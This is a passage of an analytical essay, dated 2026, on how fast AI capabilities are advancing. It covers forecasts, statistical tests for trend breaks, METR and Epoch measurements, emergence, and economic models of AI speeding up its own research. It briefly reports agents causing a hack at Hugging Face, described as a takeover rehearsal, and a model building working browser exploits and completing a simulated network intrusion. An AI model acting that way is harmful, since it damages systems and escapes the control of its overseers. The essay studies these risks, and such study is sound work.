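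Progress could also slow without reaching a hard limit. According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has improved faster lately but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. Fast progress can continue as long as investors keep paying more, so this argument is consistent with recent gains but still predicts a slowdown.

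Some sceptics also dispute that the systems are dangerous in the way the alarmed side believes. Christiano treats the Hugging Face hack as close to a rehearsal for a takeover. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, inside badly designed enclosures, and that such incidents are "totally preventable". Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. LeCun and Seymour may both be right about the cause, but neither point is very reassuring, because the hack happened at a leading company and would have done the same damage whether or not the agents had goals in any deeper sense.

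### Who gains from the warnings

Seymour borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. A company warning that its product could end humanity is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful. The warning also gives the company a reason to keep building it, since less careful people might otherwise do so first. Seymour accepts that the people who give these warnings believe them.

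The warnings came at a convenient time for the companies issuing them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reports that both companies called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed to go public within the same two weeks. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, found that talk of doom didn't put investors off. Anthropic's shares rose 17% above the offer price when they began trading on 19 November.

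LeCun worries more about regulation. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports his fear that leading companies will use the alarm to get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Yet he told Forlini that the warnings were "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The two views are compatible if frightening people loses customers but helps companies get laws that protect them, though they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear sells the product.

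Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the claim that warnings about AI are a plan to raise share prices, citing evidence about who gives them. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares. This evidence doesn't show that the warnings are true, but a plan to raise share prices can't explain all of them.

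People who play down the danger have financial interests too. Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun predicted a bubble among the big AI laboratories while raising $1 billion for his own approach. His company, AMI Labs, works on models of the physical world and would gain if investors lost faith in language models.

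A motive affects how much we should learn from a statement. In terms of odds,

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real) / (chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose the danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that an independent expert would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 30% of the time if it weren't. A warning from that expert triples the odds and raises the chance to 25%. A warning from a company that would warn 90% of the time in either case leaves the chance at 10%. The company's motive makes its warning worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to lower the chance below 10%. Reassurance from a company that would offer it regardless also leaves the chance unchanged.

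A company's conduct is a separate question from whether alarm is overstated. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) describes a statement by at least 80 researchers, executives and academics who called Anthropic reckless. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, accused its leaders of warning publicly about self-improving AI while boasting to prospective investors that this work is their "competitive advantage". Such critics condemn the company because they think the danger is real.

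### The slower forecasts

The best-known forecasts of slower AI progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on many kinds of question). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
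| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |
| Year by which AI is as likely as not to have an 80% horizon of eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

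The panel's test of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A system that transformed AI research but did mediocre legal work would fail.

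The 2050 date also assumes that AGI arrives by 2100. On that assumption, the experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Combined with the 80% chance that it arrives by 2100, their answers imply overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The strict definition explains only part of the disagreement. AI that can do all white-collar work is nearly as demanding a milestone, yet the AI Futures forecasters think it could well arrive before 2028. However, the panel answered months before METR's November report and may have changed its forecasts since.

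The survey's short-term forecasts already look cautious. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days later, METR estimated Mythos's horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, so most of the gain the experts expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

These forecasters aren't dismissive of AI. The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact will be at least comparable to agriculture's, including an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans.

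### What the two sides agree on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk late in 2025, sets out views shared by contributors to both works. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

Both groups describe AI as a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans. Before then, when AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so progress speeds up only moderately. Both groups also agree that strong AGI within a decade would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build strong AGI by making language models bigger, because it would have to learn from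 long use in the real world.

The two groups thought AI might well saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also wouldn't have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. So neither result would do much to show which side is right.

One of the shared forecasts has held up poorly. All the authors thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, with Kokotajlo's median at 2030 and Lifland's at 2035. By November 2026, according to The Business Times, Lifland was writing that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

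Their policy advice depends less on dates. They agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep it from controlling critical systems on its own. They want independent audits, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also think a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt one will happen.

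### The three cruxes

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that the alarmed view combines claims about where AI is heading with claims about how fast and how far it will go. Most of the dispute here is about speed, and it depends largely on three questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together.

- **Has progress broken from its trend?** A lasting rise in the rate of improvement on a fixed measure would undermine Marcus's case. If the rate fell back within a few months, the forecasters who moved their dates after METR's report would have reason to move them again.
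- **Does AI research now feed on itself?** Progress can speed up because companies spend more, which Garicano and Imas think explains much of the recent acceleration. The alarmed forecasts need AI's own contribution to keep growing faster than new ideas get harder to find, and to get past the human bottleneck that Narayanan describes.
- **Do gains on tests carry over to the world?** 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure it by putting AI managers in charge of a real café and shop, where they have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

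## Whether progress has broken from its trend

Analysts test whether AI progress has sped up by comparing the trend in recent models with the trend in earlier ones. They fit a line to the earlier scores, extend it to the date of a new model, and measure how far the new score lies from it. They also need to estimate how far a new score could fall from the line by chance, because the gap means little without that estimate.

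If n earlier models scatter around their line by a typical amount s, that margin is

margin = c × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)² / S)

Here t is the new model's date, m is the average date of the earlier models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between their dates and m. For 95% confidence, the multiplier c is about 2 with many earlier models and about 2.4 with eight. The last term reflects uncertainty about the trend line's slope, so the margin widens as the projection extends further ahead.

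Suppose eight frontier models came out three months apart, with scores that followed a trend of 15 points a year and a scatter of 2 points around it. A year after the eighth model, the margin of error on the trend's forecast is nearly 8 points either way. That is about six months of progress, so a single model would have to arrive half a year early to count as good evidence of a break. If the pace doubled right after the eighth model, it would take about five months for a typical new model to score above the margin.

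### GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch index

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in August 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, puts recent growth at about 15 points a year. An Epoch data insight from September 2026 puts it at 14. Thirteen months of growth at those rates predicts a score of 165 or 166 for September 2026. OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, that month, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it a score of 167.

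Astra was therefore between two and six weeks ahead of schedule, which does not indicate a break from the trend. The calculation is rough because it starts from GPT-5's own score instead of a fitted line, so any luck in that score affects the result. The 14-point rate is also based partly on models from 2026, the period being tested. The 15-point rate gives a fairer test, and Astra's score is closer to what that rate predicts.

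The same score looks like a huge jump when compared with the trend before April 2024. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after that date than before, so the earlier rate was roughly 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, so at the earlier rate the best score would have reached about 154 by September 2026, 13 points below Astra's. The pace on this index clearly changed in 2024, and there is no sign that it changed again up to September 2026.

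### The choice of starting date

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons depends even more on the trend's start date. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives doubling times of 196 days for all models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

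| Trend starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Projected horizon for April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 8.6 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 10.8 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 15.1 hours |

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", which is nearly double what the longest trend predicts and about what the shortest trend predicts. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent horizons by up to a fifth. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full fifth, the shortest trend's projection would fall to about 12 hours, and Mythos would be a little over a month ahead of it.

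In January, Cotra's median forecast was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long trend implied somewhat under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent models seemed to be improving faster.

Analysts who look at the chart before choosing a date for the break can easily find one that isn't there. In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews calculated how much stricter the test must be in that case. A change at a date fixed in advance is significant if it exceeds about two standard errors. If the analyst instead searches the middle 70% of the record for the date with the largest apparent change, that change must exceed about three standard errors.

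It is safer to choose a break date for a reason outside the data. September 2024 qualifies because that month OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch's 14-point trend starts then. A possible second break, in late 2025 or 2026, doesn't yet have an equally obvious date.

### Changes in the measuring scale

A trend line also assumes that equal distances on the chart represent equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the human completion time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from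 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour early in 2025, so the frontier moved through most of that easy part of the scale in between. The 89-day trend starts partway through it, which may explain some of the trend's steepness. But the gains since then have come on the harder part of the scale, where models must improve more to keep the same doubling time. Fithian's result therefore makes the speed-up of 2024 look smaller and the progress of 2026 look more impressive.

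METR also replaced part of its task suite in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both versions. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so the change made the trend steeper rather than shifting every horizon by the same percentage. A doubling time of 120 days on the old suite would become about 100 days on the new one, even if the models were identical. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only seven models. Its 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large.

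METR changed its tasks again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results for public models. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, mainly those where a computer can check the answer. The old trend seems to be continuing, but the new tasks make the old and new rates harder to compare directly.

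### Models that outsiders can't use

The evidence for a second break comes mostly from inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company had estimated its own speed-up since October 2025 at 1.7 times, and that METR's estimate rose to 1.9 times because it included unreleased models. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal.

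Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once at Mythos and then kept rising at the old rate. He was always sceptical of that reading but thinks it was valid. If it is right, later models should stay about the same distance above the old trend line. The unreleased models appear to pull further away from it, as they would in a true trend break.

Adding unreleased models to a chart can make steady progress appear to accelerate if the models are dated inconsistently. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year and a company always releases a model three months after finishing it. If an analyst plots the old models by release date and the newest ones by completion date, the newest points will sit almost 4 points above the earlier trend, and the line will appear to bend upwards at the end. Plotting every model by the same kind of date removes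 the illusion, but outsiders rarely know when a company finished a model.

OpenAI's numbers show a much smaller change. On the company's internal version of the Epoch index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% above Epoch's 14 points a year for the whole industry. Anthropic started from behind, so if both companies' measurements are sound, it may have accelerated sharply while the frontier as a whole did not.

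OpenAI has also published a measure on which its progress does seem to break sharply. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training in reasoning or conversation. It comes from the average

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where p is the probability the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the published chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The models became far more useful during the flat period, so most of that progress must have come from the training that happens after text prediction.

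The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is a measurement artifact. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o, which is one possible cause. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and a better model could show the same loss per token as a worse one. That would hide some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the later improvement look more abrupt. This change wouldn't explain the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again. OpenAI also admits that it measured perplexity on only a small amount of text, so the chart suggests a break but doesn't reliably date it.

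### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos is the best case for studying a possible jump, because several groups measured it and reached different conclusions. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one of its tests, Mythos turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

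The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports its own trials in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

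Late in 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to a little under five months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), it reported results above even the faster trend. Cyber skill is thus the area with the strongest outside evidence of a jump at Mythos, but it is only one area, and the one in which Anthropic's own claims were most dramatic.

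METR's measurement was less clear. The longest task in its suite took people about 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. Its estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos therefore doesn't show how far above the line Mythos was.

METR could still measure the 80% horizon. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos looked like six months of progress in two. Todd predicted in advance that if that gain carried over to METR's tasks, the 80% horizon should be around 6 hours, and he called this figure a key thing to watch. METR's estimate was about 3 hours, double the previous best but half of what Todd expected from a gain that size.

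Marcus replied that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's index. A reader's comment under Todd's post explains how this fits with Anthropic's chart: both charts use the same data but compare Mythos with different models. Epoch had not published a score for Mythos, so Naam, whose chart Marcus cited, converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch's scale and included models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was far above the line of earlier Claude models but roughly on the line of the best models from any company, because Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

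Todd puts the converted score at about 161 and notes that this is probably slightly too high. Extrapolating the trend from GPT-5 gives 159 or 160 for April 2026, so Mythos was at most about six weeks ahead of the industry. Marcus and Anthropic were answering different questions, one about the industry's progress and the other about Anthropic's.

Todd lists several explanations for the gain at Mythos. They predict different things about the models that came after it.

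| Explanation | What later models should do |
| --- | --- |
| A fluke | Fall back to the old line |
| Anthropic caught up with its rivals | Rise at the industry's rate |
| One unusually large increase in computing power | Drift back towards the old line |
| Models learned general skills for long tasks | Pull away, mainly on tests of long tasks |
| AI sped up Anthropic's research | Pull away on most tests |

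In the spring Todd favoured the first and third explanations. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such an increase every two months. By September there was some evidence from the industry as a whole. A line that starts at Mythos's estimated 161 and rises at 14 or 15 points a year reaches 167, Astra's score, in early September. The frontier had neither fallen back towards the old trend nor pulled further away from it. Anthropic's unreleased models did pull away from the company's old line, which fits the last two explanations better, though only METR and Anthropic have seen most of the evidence.

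### How a smooth gain can look sudden

Steady improvement can produce a sudden result without any break in the underlying trend. If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all ten succeed |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

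Measuring single steps would show a model that started out good and got somewhat better, while measuring only finished jobs would show it going from almost useless to dependable. AISI's network attack followed the same pattern. Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and Mythos completed 22, a moderate gain, but the number of complete attacks in ten attempts rose from none to three.

Researchers debated this effect, called emergence, in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from smaller models' results would not predict it. On three-digit addition, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored near zero, and accuracy rose steeply above a certain model size. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, tests on smaller models would give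 no warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the steepness came from the scoring. The addition tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the researchers gave partial credit on the same kind of problem, the curve became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exactly correct answer, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first.

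Wei and colleagues had already noted that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress, so the two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Later work suggests that the mirage explanation is incomplete. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's prediction loss fell below a certain level, and then began to rise. This happened even with scoring rules that give partial credit.

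Some sudden gains can still be forecast. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave models extra training on a task before testing them, which made the ability appear in weaker models. By varying the amount of extra training, they could estimate when models without it would acquire the ability. In some cases the method worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power as any they had used. At the current pace of investment, that might give less than a year's warning, and a developer has to suspect an ability before testing for it.

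A smooth curve for prediction loss doesn't solve that problem. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level on OpenAI's perplexity chart.

The other reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that an all-or-nothing score is often the right measure for harm. An attacker who completes only 22 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. A sudden rise in the all-or-nothing score can therefore matter even if the partial-credit score rises gradually.

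That is a good argument against complacency, but it should account for criminals often being able to try again. With a 10-step attack and 80% reliability per step, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, while at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds 90% of the time. If failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them, AI-assisted attacks can become dangerous well before the single-attempt success rate rises sharply. Useful applications may still look far away then, because a hospital or a bank can't use an AI system that fails nine times in ten.

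### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a current benchmark, shows both effects of measurement: steep rises in scores and changes of harness. It consists of small interactive games, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

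The raw scores rose from about 0.5% in March to 30% in July and 63% in September, which looks like a sudden jump from almost nothing. Measured as odds of success, the rise is quite steady. The odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September, so they roughly tripled each month. Odds are no more natural a measure than percentages, as Lewis would point out, but they show that the scores alone are not evidence of a change of pace between March and September.

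On the day Astra began rolling out, the foundation also published a second score for the model, 99.9%. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for all companies' models. The 99.9% came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it keeps in memory during a long game. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the benchmark. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

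The difference between the harnesses is larger than it looks. Changing the harness multiplied the odds of success by about 600, equal to nearly six months of progress if the odds triple each month. The exact figure is unreliable because scores so close to 100% exaggerate differences in odds. Still, an analyst who plotted Opus 5's score with the standard harness and Astra's 99.9% on the same line would find a very large break in the summer of 2026 that came mostly from the software around the model.

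A higher score from a better harness still reflects a real gain, because if a company can give its model a good memory system, its customers and perhaps its attackers can too. Analysts should hold the harness fixed when judging the trend, but use the strongest harness anyone is likely to build when judging what a model could do in the world. In the second case, a new harness can itself cause a sudden gain.

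### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. No trend line had predicted this result. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed, was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

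A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its main mathematics library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog. They confirmed that dozens of people could compile the code, and used two independent tools to check that it proves the hypothesis itself and not some easier statement. Several separately written programs then checked the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, but not the more general version that Alpöge also claims.

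IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by December whether to pay its $1 million prize for the proof. The institute's president said that the prize rules predate AI. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

The result surprised even Anthropic, which produced it. In August the company had said it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude but didn't expect its methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is a strong candidate for a capability shock, although few forecasters had published ranges for it.

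The proof is much weaker evidence of a trend break, because an unsolved problem is the most extreme kind of all-or-nothing test. Claude might have improved steadily at proving theorems for years, and this problem would still have been listed as unsolved until a proof was found. Companies also choose which problems to attack and announce the ones they solve. They can get a result sooner by spending more, as OpenAI reportedly did in September, when it used 10,000 agents and millions of dollars on another of the Clay problems. And Alpöge chose the promising approach, although he says Claude often outpaced him after that. The proof rules out some low estimates of what AI can do in mathematics, but it can't show when AI gained that ability.

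### How much the public record can support

Better data would help more than better statistics. Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public sources and concluded that the records were too thin. He collected 62 models up to August 2026 but found both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon for only seven. Companies had kept the computing power secret for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026 in his sample. Estimates of computing power exist for the 35 models that anyone can download, but his record contained no METR measurements of them.

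METR's time-horizon work supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's record. Those 52 measurements share tasks, human testers and statistical assumptions, so a flaw in any of these could distort the whole trend. By his calculation, the record is only as diverse as if it came from fewer than two equally large sources. He chose the sample partly for its links to METR's data, so the 73% describes his collection and not the whole field. Epoch's index, for example, draws on dozens of benchmarks. But it can't fully replace METR's series, because much of the argument over an intelligence explosion concerns long software and research tasks.

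Costa recommends that whenever researchers revise a benchmark, they should run a broad set of older models on both versions. He estimates that reliably detecting a 10% change in the scale would take about 31 models, instead of the seven METR used. An error of this kind couldn't explain away an acceleration of 1.9 times, which is much larger than 10%, but it could account for the difference between OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and Epoch's 14.

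The missing data on computing power are harder to work around. A company's scores can rise faster because it bought more chips or because it learned to use them better, and outsiders can't tell these causes apart for most of the leading models of 2026.

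## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The alarming forecasts are right only if AI's help with research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists have a standard model of these two effects, and by late 2026 they had just enough data to try applying it to AI.

### When the loop fades and when it runs away

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start from economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers reach the same ability with less computing power. By their figures, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

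Stripped down, the model is

pace of progress = research effort / difficulty of the next advance

Better algorithms change both parts of the fraction. They make AI more capable, which adds research effort, but finding them uses up the easier ideas. Suppose each doubling of efficiency multiplies the difficulty by 2^d and, through better AI, multiplies the research effort by 2^f. If the number of researchers and chips stays fixed, then

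time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(d − f)

Cunningham and colleagues use historical figures that imply d is about 1. Efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, so companies had to double their effort with every doubling of efficiency to keep the same pace. The table uses that value and starts from a doubling time of eight months, which is close to tripling every year.

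| Doubling | Months if f = 0.5 | Months if f = 1 | Months if f = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 23 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| All five | 90 | 40 | 22.5 |

With f at 0.5, AI helps the researchers, but each doubling still takes about 40% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing unless the company keeps hiring people and buying chips. With f at 1.5, each doubling takes about 30% less time than the one before, and in theory an infinite number of further doublings would happen within another five months.

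The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because fully automated research can also slow down. The key threshold in their model is "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI alone is enough to speed up progress without growth in staff or computing power. This is close to what Kokotajlo and others mean by an intelligence explosion.

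A company can also cross the threshold for a while and then fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it infinitely efficient would cut the total by only half. Some processes are also close to a natural ceiling. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and think it very likely. From outside, the first year of a growth spurt could look just like the start of a runaway loop.

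### What a fixed supply of chips does

Erdil's thought experiment about a software-only singularity holds computing power fixed, and this limit may stop the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and 10% to the final training of models.

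Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so that

research effort = √(labour × experiments)

If the number of chips stays fixed, quadrupling the labour with AI only doubles the research effort. In the table, an f of 1.5 from labour becomes 0.75, so a feedback loop that would have accelerated dies out instead. If every idea needs its own experiment and the chips are already fully used, more AI labour adds nothing.

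Optimists about the loop can reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This reply is strongest if small experiments accurately predict what will work in large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against that assumption from Hans Gundlach and others. The efficiency of the main stage of training grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only at large scale. In the extreme case, a company with a fixed supply of chips would accumulate algorithms that it lacked the computing power to use, and its models would stop improving.

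Nobody knows how well extra researchers can make up for missing chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to estimate it from how companies responded to changes in wages and chip prices, but their results were inconclusive. The formula with the square root is therefore only an illustration.

In practice, the number of chips grows, because better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which train better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the algorithmic one. It can also meet obstacles that algorithms can't remove, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

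### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has raised scores by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double the research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

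They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. This corresponds to an f of a little under 0.6 in the table, so the loop would fade without more people and chips. The estimate is also generous, because the staff probably overstate their gain and their labour is only part of what research needs.

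This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that puts the improvement from all sources at tenfold. If research effort still only tripled, each unit of effort would have produced about twice as much progress, and the threshold would drop to around 7% per point, below the 9% estimate. But halving the staff's reported gain to twofold would lower that estimate to about 4%, which is below the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and it is weak evidence for either answer.

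They also expect the return to have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would hide. METR's November study contains a hint of such a rise. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Five successive gains of 15% also double productivity, so these reports would exceed the threshold if the two models were less than five points apart. If labour counts for only half of research, the models would have to be within about two and a half points of each other. Exaggeration matters less in this comparison because it cancels out if staff exaggerated equally both times.

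### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

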